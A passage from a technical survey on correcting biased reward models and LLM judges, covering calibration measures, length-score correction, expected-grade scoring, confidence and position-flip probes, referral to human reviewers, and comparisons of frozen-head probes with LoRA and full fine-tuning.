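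Most errors remain even in the best results. The average reward model's accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench Hard, where guessing would score 50%. After the combined edits, accuracy was 89.8% on safety questions but below chance on chat (44.8%), code (43.7%) and mathematics (48.0%), where the edited models still chose the better-presented wrong answer more often than the correct one. On Arena-StyleConflict, the edits raised average accuracy only to chance level.

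The Skywork model, trained in full on curated data, scored much higher, at 86.5%. It had far better labels than the models BiasReducer edited, and a different backbone from most of them, so the remaining errors do not necessarily come from the representations. BiasReducer can adjust the head along at most four directions, all chosen to track surface attributes, while a head fitted to labelled comparisons can change its weights along thousands.

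## Correcting scores and confidence after training

Editing a head requires access to a reward model's weights, and a prompted judge has no head to edit. An engineer can instead correct the evaluator's output without changing the evaluator, using information that ranges from the score alone to the hidden states that produced it. The information a method uses determines whether it can change which response ranks higher or only the evaluator's confidence.

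| Information used | Typical correction | Can a different response win? |
|---|---|---|
| The score alone | Divide every score by a constant | No |
| The score and a measured feature | Subtract the average score of responses of that length | Yes |
| The probability of every grade | Average the grades, weighted by probability | Yes, and ties become rare |
| The hidden state | Fit a probe that predicts whether the verdict is right | Only if the engineer reverses verdicts that are probably wrong |

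### Measuring confidence

An evaluator is well calibrated if its verdicts are right as often as its confidence implies. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, write perfect calibration as

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. It sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, usually ten, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its share of the verdicts:

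ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence in a verdict and y is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both measures.

A low ECE doesn't mean that an evaluator's confidence is informative. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time. If it always reports 100% confidence, its ECE and Brier score are both 0.30. If it always reports 70%, its ECE falls to 0 and its Brier score to 0.21, but its confidence doesn't help tell good verdicts from bad ones. If it reports 90% for half of its verdicts and 50% for the rest, and is right at those rates, its ECE is still 0 but its Brier score falls to 0.17.

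### Rescaling the score

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a two-point gap between the reward model scores of two responses implies an 88% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one. If people prefer it in only 70% of such pairs, dividing all scores by 2.36 reduces the gap to 0.85 and the implied probability to 70%. This method, called temperature scaling, never changes which response scores higher, and neither does any other strictly increasing rescaling.

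Temperature scaling keeps the pairs in the same order of confidence, so it can't improve the choice of which verdicts to check first. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, measured how well several kinds of confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones on JudgeBench. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, the AUROC was 0.515 with the model's own token probabilities and 0.516 after temperature scaling.

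### Subtracting the average score for a length

A correction that also uses the response's length can reorder responses. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat a reward model's score as the sum of an unbiased reward and a bonus that depends only on length:

r(x) = r*(x) + b(length)

If long and short responses are equally good on average, any difference between their average scores must come from the bonus. The method therefore estimates the average score m at each length and subtracts it from r.

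Few responses have exactly the same length, so the team estimated m by local regression. For each response, they took the others closest to it in length and weighted each by (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is its difference in length and D is the largest difference among them. They fitted a straight line to these scores and read off its value at the response's length, then refitted it several times with less weight on outliers. This requires no preference labels, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

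Suppose responses of 200 characters score 1.0 on average and responses of 600 characters score 1.8. A right answer of 200 characters scores 1.3, and a wrong one of 600 characters scores 1.9. The correction subtracts the average score for each length, leaving the right answer with 1.3 − 1.0 = 0.3 and the wrong one with 1.9 − 1.8 = 0.1, so the right answer now scores higher.

Across 33 reward models, local regression raised the average score on the older RewardBench by 2.9 points. Deducting 0.001 points per character before the regression raised the gain to 3.11 points. A few models lost up to about a point. The average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02, while the fixed deduction alone lowered it to 0.21. A fixed deduction is hard to set because reward models use different scales, so the same amount can be negligible for one model and excessive for another.

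The method also works for other features that a program can count. Correcting for headers, lists and bold text gained 1.9 points. Correcting for these and length together gained 2.6, less than correcting for length alone, perhaps because formatting and length overlap. The team also applied the method to a GPT-4 judge by converting its preference probabilities into score differences. Training four language models on corrected scores instead of the original ones raised their length-adjusted win rates by about 7 to 10 points.

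### When longer answers are better

The method can't separate an undeserved bonus for length from a deserved one. In the example above, the average score rises by 0.8 from short to long responses. Suppose 0.5 of this rise is deserved because the longer responses are more complete. The correction should then subtract only 0.3, and a long response that originally led a short one by 0.6 should still lead by 0.3. The full correction subtracts all 0.8, which puts the long response 0.2 behind.

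Huang and colleagues acknowledge that quality can depend on length in some sets of prompts, such as one where every user asks for a concise answer. They therefore multiply the correction by an adjustable constant γ. In the example, γ = 0.375 removes exactly the undeserved part. But an engineer needs some labels or prior knowledge to set γ, because the right value can't be determined from the scores and lengths alone.

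On RewardBench, always picking the shorter response is right 60% of the time, and 90% of the time on the hardest chat questions. The best average result came with γ = 1.4, which penalises length instead of just removing the preference for it. The reported gains therefore probably overstate what the method would achieve where length and quality are unrelated, and the method could do harm where longer answers are better.

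Pooling responses to different prompts creates another problem, because preference training doesn't determine the general level of the scores for each prompt. If prompts that call for long answers happen to have low scores, the fitted curve slopes down, and subtracting it gives long responses a bonus. The team avoided this for the GPT-4 judge by regressing score differences on length differences within each prompt.

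### Using the probabilities of all grades

An AI judge that grades one response at a time usually outputs a whole number, which discards much of what the model computed. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve judges grade each response ten times. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common grade only 70–80% of the time. Ties were also frequent. On a scale of 1 to 5, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge graded the preferred response higher in 50% of pairs and graded both responses the same in another 43%.

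The remedy is to read the probability p(i) that the judge assigns to each grade i and compute the expected grade:

S = Σ i · p(i)

Suppose 8 is the most likely grade for two responses, with probability 0.6 for each. If the first response has probability 0.3 on 9 and 0.1 on 7, its expected grade is 8.2. If the second has 0.1 on 9 and 0.3 on 7, its expected grade is 7.8, so the expected grade breaks the tie. It can also reverse a ranking when the response with the higher most likely grade has much of its probability on low grades.

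The team compared this with two alternatives. One asks the judge whether the response is good and uses the probability of "yes". The other trains a probe on the hidden state using preference pairs. The table gives average accuracy (%) over ten sets of response pairs, with ties in the ordinary grades broken at random.

| Judge | Ordinary grade, 1–10 | Expected grade | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
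|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1, 70B | 78 | 82 | 74 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 76 | 80 | 75 | not tested |
| Phi-4, 14B | 74 | 80 | 76 | 80 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 74 | 64 | 78 | 78 |
| Prometheus, 7B | 66 | 0 | 7 | 73 |

Using the expected grade improved three judges by four to six points without any training. The gain probably comes largely from breaking ties between responses, because these judges' correlation with human and GPT-4 grades hardly changed (Phi-4's was 0.59 either way). Ties matter more when judges rank 22 responses to the same prompt, and on that task the Llama judge's correlation with a GPT-5 ranking rose from 0.30 to 0.45.

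The method failed for the other two judges. Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for judging, did not follow the new prompts, so it gave the grade tokens almost no probability. Girrbach and colleagues attribute Qwen3's failure to poorly calibrated output probabilities. The cause could also be simpler, because Qwen models split numbers into single digits. A grade of 10 then begins with the same token as a grade of 1, so the formula would count an excellent response as a terrible one. An engineer should test the expected grade on a few labelled pairs before relying on it.

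The probes recovered a useful signal from both of these judges, but some of their results on individual benchmarks look wrong. The probes for the two 14-billion-parameter judges reportedly reach 88–90% on JudgeBench, where Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes barely beat chance. The same 14-billion-parameter judges' probes reportedly reach 84–87% on MT-Bench, where human annotators agree with each other only 65% of the time. These results may be in the wrong columns, which would not affect the probes' averages.

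*Beyond the Surface* (Lai et al., 2025) introduces LAGER, which calculates the expected grade using every layer of the network. It combines the logits for the possible grades across layers and converts the result into probabilities, which it uses to compute the expected grade. On three benchmarks of graded responses, LAGER improved rank correlation with human scores by up to 7.5% over the best alternative. Without using reasoning, it also matched or beat methods in which the judge reasons before grading.

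A judge's probabilities are a poor guide to how much people disagree. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) compared judges' distributions over verdicts with those of human annotators and found that, without special training, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them typically exceeded 2. A judge that put 99.5% on one of two verdicts when people were evenly split would have a divergence of about 2. The expected grade can help rank responses, but it is not a reliable estimate of the average human grade.

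### Probes that estimate confidence

Radharapu and colleagues trained a linear probe to estimate how likely a judge's verdict is to be right. Their judges generate written reasoning, including any doubts, followed by a verdict. The probe uses the hidden state of the last token at a middle layer to predict whether the verdict matches the label, and was trained with the Brier score as the loss.

They trained each probe on 4,000 examples from the PPE benchmark, half with objectively correct answers and half with human preferences. They compared it with the confidence the judge states in words and with repeated sampling, which runs the judge ten times and takes the share of runs that agree with the majority as its confidence. The table gives ECE in percentage points, averaged over six judges with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

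| Test data | Stated confidence | Ten samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, correctness | 13.4 | 16.5 | 4.2 |
| PPE, preferences | 16.4 | 16.8 | 6.6 |
| JudgeBench | 16.2 | 19.0 | 8.5 |
| RewardBench | 4.0 | 8.2 | 12.9 |

The probe was the best calibrated on PPE and on JudgeBench, which it had not trained on, and used about a tenth of the computation of repeated sampling. It was the worst calibrated on RewardBench, where the judges are right about 86% of the time, compared with 58–79% on the various parts of PPE. A probe that has learned the PPE success rates is therefore too cautious on RewardBench, while the judges' stated confidence is high almost everywhere, which suits an easy benchmark. Radharapu and colleagues argue that caution is desirable in fields such as medicine, where accepting a wrong verdict is harmful. The excess caution is still a calibration error, but a few labels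 from the new data might be enough to correct it.

The probe was much less effective at distinguishing right verdicts from wrong ones. On JudgeBench, its AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across seven judges, and for five of them it beat stated confidence by two points or less. Most of the improvement in ECE therefore seems to come from lowering confidence overall. Rescaling the stated confidence with the same 4,000 labels might achieve much of the same improvement, but the calibration comparison did not include it.

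A confidence probe leaves the verdict as it is. But if there are only two possible verdicts, one that is less than 50% likely to be right should be reversed, so a good enough probe could also work as a new head. It would then have to identify specific mistakes, which requires much more than getting the average confidence right.

### Predicting when answer order matters

Other probes predict one kind of unreliability, such as position bias. An engineer can detect this bias by running the judge on both orders of the answers, but that doubles the computation. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) fitted linear probes to the hidden state just before the verdict in one order to predict whether swapping the answers would change the preferred response.

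Swapping the order of the answers changed 31–50% of the verdicts from four judges with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 534 JudgeBench pairs. Repeating the same order changed none of the verdicts in a check on 100 pairs. The probes predicted the flips with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.85, which was 0.06 to 0.11 higher than a classifier that used the judge's choice, stated confidence and verdict logits, along with the answers' lengths. Without any refitting, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.85 on 1,802 comparisons from MT-Bench, so they had not just learned the quirks of one benchmark.

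A predicted flip is a useful warning, because the judges were right on only 47–51% of the pairs whose verdicts flipped, against 60–69% of the others. It doesn't show which response is better, and even the stable verdicts were wrong about a third of the time. An engineer could have the judge compare the responses in the second order only when the predicted risk of a flip is high, but Shaik and colleagues did not test this or measure how much it would save.

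### Abstention and referral to people

Knowing that a verdict is doubtful is useful even when nothing can correct it, because the system can abstain and refer the pair to a person. Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs. It is right on 90% of 500 pairs, 60% of another 300 and 50% of the last 200, and a calibrated probe reports these probabilities. A wrong verdict costs $10. A human review costs $2 and is right 95% of the time. Referring a pair with confidence p is worthwhile if

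10 × (0.95 − p) > 2

that is, if p is below 0.75. The system therefore refers 500 pairs. The judge makes 50 errors on the pairs it keeps and the reviewers make 25, so the total cost is $1,000 for reviews and $750 for errors. Without referral, the judge would make 270 errors and cost $2,700. An overconfident judge that reported at least 90% on every pair would refer none and cost the same $2,700. Referring 500 random pairs would cost $2,600.

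Calibration matters here because the threshold is calculated from costs. If the system instead sent the 500 least certain pairs to people, only the order of the confidence values would matter. The threshold also depends on the reviewers' accuracy. If they were right only two thirds of the time, it would drop to 0.47 and no referral would be worth its cost.

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested abstention with the lens probes they had fitted to 50 frozen judges. They ranked pairs by confidence, computed the accuracy on the most confident share, and averaged this accuracy over all share sizes. Each table cell lists the ordinary accuracy on all pairs, then this average. The judge's confidence is the margin between its two verdicts.

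| Benchmark | Judge's own verdict, both orders | Lens probe |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial | 45.6 → 43.1 | 75.8 → 82.2 |
| RewardBench 2 | 68.4 → 74.4 | 84.0 → 92.1 |
| MT-Bench | 69.7 → 78.0 | 73.9 → 82.3 |
| JudgeBench | 54.5 → 56.7 | 54.0 → 55.5 |
| HH-RLHF | 58.2 → 62.2 | 56.3 → 59.2 |

On adversarial LLMBar, keeping only the judge's most confident verdicts made the results worse, because the judge was more confident when it was wrong. The probe led the judge by 39 points after selection, but it already led by about 30 on the full set, so most of its lead came from better verdicts rather than better confidence. On the other benchmarks, selection helped the judge about as much as the probe, and on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF the judge's own margin was a slightly better guide to which verdicts to keep.

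The researchers also simulated a system that decides pairs automatically only if it can be right at least 90% of the time, and refers the rest to people. It decided every pair on RewardBench 2 and 88% on the easy part of the older RewardBench, but none on the hard sets of subjective preferences. Length predicts nearly all the labels on RewardBench 2, so the system may have decided every pair there by relying on a pattern that new data would not share. A confidence threshold set on one kind of data needs checking against fresh labels before the system applies it to another kind.

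## New heads compared with fine-tuning

A new head can't use information that the frozen representation lacks, whereas fine-tuning can change the representation. The difference in accuracy between the two methods measures the loss from freezing only if both are trained on the same labels and tested on the same items. For example, the Skywork reward model did far better on RM-Bench Hard than the edited heads, but it was also trained on 26 million curated pairs.

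### What the gap measures

Even with equal labels, the gap mixes the cost of freezing with the shortcomings of training. Let f* again be the best head on the frozen representation, and let g* be the best network that fine-tuning could reach. Fine-tuning could leave the backbone alone and change only the head, so err(g*) is at most err(f*). The cost of freezing is err(f*) − err(g*), but an experiment compares a fitted head f̂ with a fine-tuned network ĝ:

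err(f̂) − err(ĝ) = [err(f*) − err(g*)] + [err(f̂) − err(f*)] − [err(ĝ) − err(g*)]

The second bracket is how far the fitted head falls short of the best head, mostly because labels are limited. The third is the corresponding shortfall for fine-tuning. This shortfall can also come from a bad learning rate, too few passes over the data, or an awkward output format.

Suppose the best possible head has an error rate of 20% and the best possible fine-tuned network has one of 12%, so freezing the representation raises the lowest achievable error rate by 8 points. With few labels, the trained head might still do better, with an error rate of 25% against 30% for the fine-tuned network. With many more labels, the rates might fall to 20.5% and 14%, and fine-tuning would do better. A head's lower error rate is therefore not proof that the representation is complete.

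### Probes against prompt fixes

Mukherjee and Sitaram compared their lens probe, which uses one reading per layer, with three fixes that leave the judge's internals alone. They ran six judges on four benchmarks and allowed 256 human labels for each combination.

| Method | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Verdict, one order | 56.8 |
| Majority of five sampled verdicts | 58.1 |
| Verdict, averaged over both orders | 60.0 |
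| Prompt that says to ignore length and position | 61.7 |
| Lens probe | 68.2 |

The probe's whole advantage came from adversarial LLMBar and RewardBench 2, where it beat the three fixes by 17 to 21 points. It trailed them by 1 to 5 points on JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena. Repeated sampling helps little because a biased judge's samples mostly share the same bias.

The equal label budget makes the comparison less fair than it seems, because none of the three fixes uses labels. Length predicts most of the labels on adversarial LLMBar and RewardBench 2, so access to labels could by itself explain much of the probe's lead. A judge prompted with some of the labelled pairs as examples would have been a stronger baseline.

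### Probes against LoRA and full fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few weights. It keeps each weight matrix fixed and learns a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the correction has about 131,000 weights instead of 16.8 million. Unlike a new head, LoRA changes the hidden states. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained LoRA and the lens probe on the same 256 labels, using four judges and three benchmarks. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

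| Method | LLMBar, adversarial | JudgeBench | PKU-SafeRLHF | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 43.7 | 54.7 | 66.7 | 55.0 |
| Lens probe | 77.4 | 53.7 | 59.2 | 63.4 |
| LoRA | 88.1 | 53.7 | 75.3 | 72.4 |

On average, the lens probe gained about half as much as LoRA, and on LLMBar three quarters as much. On the safety comparisons of PKU-SafeRLHF it made the judges worse, while LoRA improved them by almost 9 points. Some of this gap is due to the choice of head. In the larger study of 50 judges, a probe on full hidden states, which was not included in this comparison, beat the lens probe by about 9 points on LLMBar and 2.5 on PKU-SafeRLHF. On JudgeBench, LoRA was no better than the lens probe, so unfreezing the network did not help there, at least with 256 labels.

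A second experiment gave the opposite ranking. The researchers fine-tuned all the weights of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral judge on 3,349 labels, used the same labels to fit a lens probe to the original judge, and tested both on 590 new pairs.

| Benchmark (test pairs) | Original judge | Full fine-tuning | Lens probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 (225) | 78.7 | 81.8 | 89.3 |
| LLMBar (47) | about 51 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
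| JudgeBench (93) | 54.8 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (225) | 71.6 | 56.9 | 70.7 |
| All (590) | 70.0 | 65.9 | 75.3 |

The fine-tuned judge ended up worse than the judge it started from. This was a failure of training, not evidence about the limits of either representation. Training mainly taught the judge to state its verdict in the expected format, which it had done only 0.3% of the time before. Mukherjee and Sitaram used a standard recipe without tuning its settings, and they do not claim that probes beat well-tuned fine-tuning in general. Their caution seems justified, because in their LoRA experiment, LoRA raised accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF with a thirteenth as many labels, although on different judges.

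The probe's 4.9-point lead over the original judge is more reliable (95% interval 1.7 to 8.3) because it comes from comparing their predictions on the same items. But most of that lead comes from RewardBench 2, where length predicts nearly every label. The probe's clearest advantage is its size, which is 164 bytes compared with 94 gigabytes for the fine-tuned judge.

### Why probes beat LoRA in another study

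Maiya and colleagues found that probes outperformed both LoRA and full fine-tuning when all three were trained on 5,000 examples. This held for Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, both on the quality of summaries and stories and on common sense.

The number of labels can't explain the disagreement by itself. More labels should favour LoRA, yet it won with 256 and lost with 5,000. One likely reason is that Maiya and colleagues' probes use the whole hidden state, which has thousands of entries, whereas the lens probe uses a few dozen numbers. Another is that the tasks differ. On adversarial LLMBar, the shorter answer is usually right, and LoRA can probably learn such a simple rule from few examples. Judging whether a story is coherent or shows empathy has no such shortcut, and people disagree about the answer.

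Maiya and colleagues say the gap between fine-tuning and probes also depends on the task. Fine-tuning came much closer to the probes on common sense, where answers are more objective, than on text quality. They argue that fine-tuning needs many more labels to match people's subjective ratings because it adjusts many more weights, and they expect it to overtake the probes eventually.

Poor training is at least as plausible an explanation for the fine-tuned judges' results. On text quality, they did worse than even the probe that used no labels. The starting network already contained the direction that this probe found, so a good training procedure with 5,000 labels should have done at least as well. Maiya and colleagues trained the judges for only one pass over the data. Comparing a full hidden-state probe with a carefully tuned LoRA on the same items could settle the question, but neither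 study did this.

### What happens with more labels

Adding labels until the head stops improving gives a better estimate of how much accuracy is lost by freezing the backbone. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model. One version kept the backbone frozen and trained a small nonlinear head. The table shows accuracy after training on 40,000 preference pairs and on 400,000. The last two columns are benchmarks that differ from the training data.

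| What was trained | Same kind of data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 63.9 → 63.8 | 68.6 → 66.4 | 68.2 → 69.5 |
| Whole network | 68.8 → 72.1 | 70.3 → 73.4 | 69.1 → 71.2 |
| Whole network, with a text-writing loss | 71.5 → 73.2 | 78.7 → 79.8 | 73.0 → 73.4 |

On familiar data, ten times as many pairs did not improve the frozen head, so a shortage of labels does not explain its deficit. The 8.3-point deficit with 400,000 pairs is therefore probably close to the loss caused by freezing for this model and this kind of head. The frozen head also trailed on both unfamiliar benchmarks, with either number of pairs.

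However, this backbone had never been trained as a reward model. The result is a warning about building a reward model from a frozen chat model. Freezing the backbone could reduce accuracy much less when repairing a reward model whose backbone has already learned from preferences. A badly regularised head also makes the drop in accuracy from freezing look larger than it is. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) reports that a penalty on the absolute size of the weights raised the accuracy of a head on a frozen 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

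*Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) found a similar pattern in reward learning outside language models. For a standard multi-task baseline, freezing the representation made little difference when there were few preference queries, but fine-tuning performed better as queries were added. With features trained specifically for reuse, freezing was consistently better.

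### How fine-tuning can damage good features

Fine-tuning can also make a representation worse. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared fine-tuning with training a new linear head on ten image-classification tests. Fine-tuning was more accurate on familiar kinds of image (85% vs. 83%) but less accurate on unfamiliar kinds (59% vs. 66%).

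This explanation holds even in a tiny linear network. Let the input have two entries, x₁ and x₂, and let the right output be x₁ + x₂. Suppose pretraining has produced the feature 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. This feature is ideal because a head that multiplies it by 2 always gives the right output. If x₂ is zero in all the new training data, fitting only the head still gives a multiplier of 2, so the network also works when x₂ is not zero.

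Fine-tuning starts with an untrained head, with a multiplier of, say, 0, and adjusts the head and the feature together. The weight on x₂ never changes, because x₂ is always zero in training. The weight on x₁ grows from 0.5 to about 1.06, and the multiplier grows to about 0.94. Their product is 1, so the network fits the training data perfectly, but it now computes x₁ + 0.47x₂, which is wrong whenever x₂ is not zero.

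Kumar and colleagues proposed training the head first and then fine-tuning the whole model. In the example, the trained head leaves no error for fine-tuning to correct, so the feature stays intact. On the image tests, this method did 1% better than ordinary fine-tuning on familiar images and 10% better on unfamiliar ones. They also found that fine-tuning can do better on unfamiliar data if the pretrained features are poor or the new data differ only slightly from the old.

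Later work qualifies the remedy. *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023) points out that when a head already fits the training data perfectly, no error remains to change the features, and reports better results from stopping the head's training early. *Lipsum-FT* (2024) tested the remedy on CLIP, a model that links images and text, and found that it performed no better on unfamiliar data than other ways of initializing the head. Fine-tuning can still cause the damage. In *Now We Know?* (2026), a comparison of two models for satellite images, fine-tuning lowered one score from 0.619 to 0.569 when the model divided the images into coarse patches, but clearly helped with fine patches.

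For reward models, the best evidence is the last row of the table above. Yang and colleagues kept the layer that the language model used to choose its next word and trained it alongside the reward head, so that the hidden states had to remain useful for writing text. With 400,000 pairs, this added 1.1 points on familiar data and 6.4 on HHH-Alignment. The larger gain on unfamiliar data is consistent with ordinary training damaging general features, although the extra loss may also simply prevent overfitting. Meta's developers froze the language layers of a reward model when they extended it to images. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that this generally gave better accuracy, especially on judgments that depended on knowledge or language quality.

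Fine-tuning a finished evaluator on a narrow set of corrections particularly risks damaging its features. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a finished reward model on corrective examples harmed its general usefulness more than training a new one on the original and corrective data together did. Freezing the backbone avoids this damage, but the new head can still generalize poorly. When Mukherjee and Sitaram applied a probe fitted on LLMBar to RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 29 points.

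### Linear heads on the generator's own hidden states

In best-of-N sampling, the model that writes the responses has already computed hidden states for them. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, trained a small head, SWIFT, on those states instead of passing the text to a separate reward model. For each token t, SWIFT joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector and computes two linear functions of it, a reward r_t and a gate. The gate passes through σ to give a weight g_t between 0 and 1, and the response's score is the weighted average

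R = Σ g_t·r_t / Σ g_t

The head has 180,000 to 300,000 parameters. Guo and colleagues trained it on 6,000 questions per dataset, each with eight answers labelled right or wrong. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen answers on two mathematics benchmarks, averaged over three generators and over 4, 16 and 64 answers per question.

| Scorer | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | 57.5 | 89.0 |
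| Skywork, 8B | 52.9 | 85.4 |
| Eurus, 7B | 51.0 | 84.8 |
| Eurus, fine-tuned on SWIFT's data | 51.1 | 88.4 |

In the last row, the only one that matches SWIFT's training data, SWIFT leads by 6.4 points on MATH but 0.6 on GSM8K. Fine-tuning barely changed Eurus's performance on MATH, perhaps because Eurus had little left to learn from such data or because the fine-tuning went badly.

The comparison also changes both the training method and the underlying model. SWIFT trains a small head on the frozen generator, while Eurus is a separate, fine-tuned reward model. The generator's hidden states may reflect its uncertainty while solving the problem, which a separate reward model can't access because it receives only the finished text. To isolate the effect of freezing, one would have to fine-tune a copy of the generator as a reward model or fit a linear head to Eurus.

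The results show that a generator's hidden states contain a usable signal of correctness. In a preliminary test on Llama 3.1 8B, a linear classifier distinguished right from wrong solutions with about 80% accuracy at every layer. Some of that accuracy could come from recognising hard questions, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same question. SWIFT's selections are stronger evidence, because choosing among 64 answers per MATH question raised the same model's accuracy from 47.2% to 62.6%.

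### Retraining on reweighted preference pairs

Retraining the whole network doesn't necessarily give a better evaluator if the preference pairs stay the same. *Patterning in Practice* describes a method that changes how much each pair counts:

1. Train a reward model on 74,508 preference pairs in the ordinary way.
2. Sample many slightly altered versions of it. For each pair, measure whether the versions with a lower loss on that pair also have a lower loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard parts of RM-Bench. If they do, giving the pair more weight should improve that part.
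3. Compute the smallest changes in the weights that should lower the Hard loss and raise the Easy loss.
4. Retrain on the reweighted pairs. Where a weight is negative, as it was for 5.3% of pairs, swap the chosen and rejected responses.

For a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, this raised Hard accuracy by 14.2 points, from 42.4% to 56.6%. Easy accuracy fell by 14.0 points, Normal by 1.5, and the overall average by 0.4. The method was designed to lower Easy performance, on the reasoning that a model with less style bias should gain less when style favours the right answer. But the drop in Normal accuracy means the new model was no better at judging content when styles matched.

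The gain was also uneven. Hard accuracy rose by 36 points on chat but only 0.3 on code. On safety prompts that the model should answer, Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The team traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which annotators had preferred a long, helpful answer to a short refusal. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, presumably because they reward length. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the loss from 44 points to 13 and kept the gain on Hard pairs. Setting separate targets for each subject avoided the drop and raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points, but it gained only 10.2 points on Hard and lost 4.3 on RewardBench 2.

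These figures make the method look better than it is, because it used RM-Bench's own answers to set the weights. Estimating those weights took about 2,000 GPU-hours. The same weights worked nearly as well or better on Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, adding 16.0 and 13.6 points, but added only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B. Sun and colleagues' edit of early-layer features gained up to 13.2 points on Hard pairs without retraining, when they also used RM-Bench to choose what to edit.

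The team retrained the whole network each time, so the experiment doesn't show whether the backbone had to change. Fitting only a new head to the same reweighted pairs would test this directly and take little compute, since the weights already exist.

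## Using repaired evaluators to train and oversee models

Most benchmarks test an evaluator on ranking two responses, or at most a handful. In practice, an evaluator may have to pick the best of 64 responses, or score thousands of responses to train a model. Suppose only one of 64 responses is right, and each wrong one has a 5% chance of outscoring it. If those chances were independent, the right response would come first only about 4% of the time, even though the evaluator is 95% accurate on pairs. Real errors overlap, so the effect is usually smaller, but selection still favours responses that the repaired evaluator still overrates. It is therefore better to judge a repair by the responses that a system picks, or learns to write, using the repaired evaluator.

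### Length edits in best-of-N selection

Fein and colleagues tested their length edit on answers from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which answered each question 64 times. They estimated the length direction on 512 school mathematics questions and tested the edit on 807 others. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the highest-scoring answer was correct. The last column shows results for the post-hoc correction by Huang, Qiu and colleagues, which subtracts the average score of responses of similar length.

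| Reward model | Original | Length edit | Length correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 32.8 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 65.8 | 65.7 | 66.2 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 71.9 | 71.9 | 71.3 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 71.5 | 71.3 | 67.9 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 68.3 | 68.5 | 68.3 |
| Mean | 62.1 | 62.8 | 61.2 |

The edit raised the mean by 0.7 points, entirely because of DeBERTa. The four newer models' results changed by 0.2 points or less. Yet the same kind of edit had raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on padded solutions from 56% to 75%. The difference is probably that nobody had deliberately padded the candidate answers this time. The newer reward models' scores were almost unrelated to length within a question (correlations from −0.02 to 0.03), so the edit had little to correct. DeBERTa's correlation was 0.30, and the edit brought it close to zero. A flaw that researchers can provoke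 with rewritten answers may matter little for the answers a system has to choose from in practice.

The team also tested open-ended requests from the AlpacaEval benchmark. They estimated a new length direction from the two longest and two shortest responses to each of 293 prompts, then tested the edit on 512 other prompts. The average absolute correlation between score and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. They also compared the edited and original models' picks using a length-adjusted win rate, where 50% means no difference. The edited version won 51.5–54.4% of the time for four of the five reward models, but only 46.2% for the AllenAI model, the only one that had leaned towards shorter responses before the edit.

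The length correction did worse than the edit on both tasks, although it worked as intended. It cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all AlpacaEval prompts pooled, but the correlation within prompts rose slightly, to 0.12. Best-of-N selection only compares responses to the same prompt, so the pooled correlation is the wrong one to reduce.

Pooling easy and hard questions can make the length correction favour a wrong answer. Suppose easy questions get answers of about 100 words that score 5, and hard questions get answers of about 200 words that score 1. The pooled curve then falls by 0.04 per word. On a hard question, a right answer of 180 words scores 1.5 and a wrong one of 220 words scores 1.0. Subtracting the curve's values at those lengths, 1.8 and 0.2, gives corrected scores of −0.3 for the right answer and 0.8 for the wrong one. Something similar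 may have happened on the mathematics questions, where the correction left all five reward models favouring longer answers. The within-prompt comparison that Huang, Qiu and colleagues used for their GPT-4 judge might help.

### Selection and training with BiasReducer

Liu, Miao and colleagues tested their edited heads with one reward model, built on Mistral 7B, and two small language models that answered users' requests. The combined edits had raised this reward model's accuracy on Arena-StyleConflict from 20.3% to 56.1%, the largest gain among their five models. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the responses from 1 to 10 and flagged needless length and sycophancy. Its instructions were not to reward length, formatting or a confident tone.

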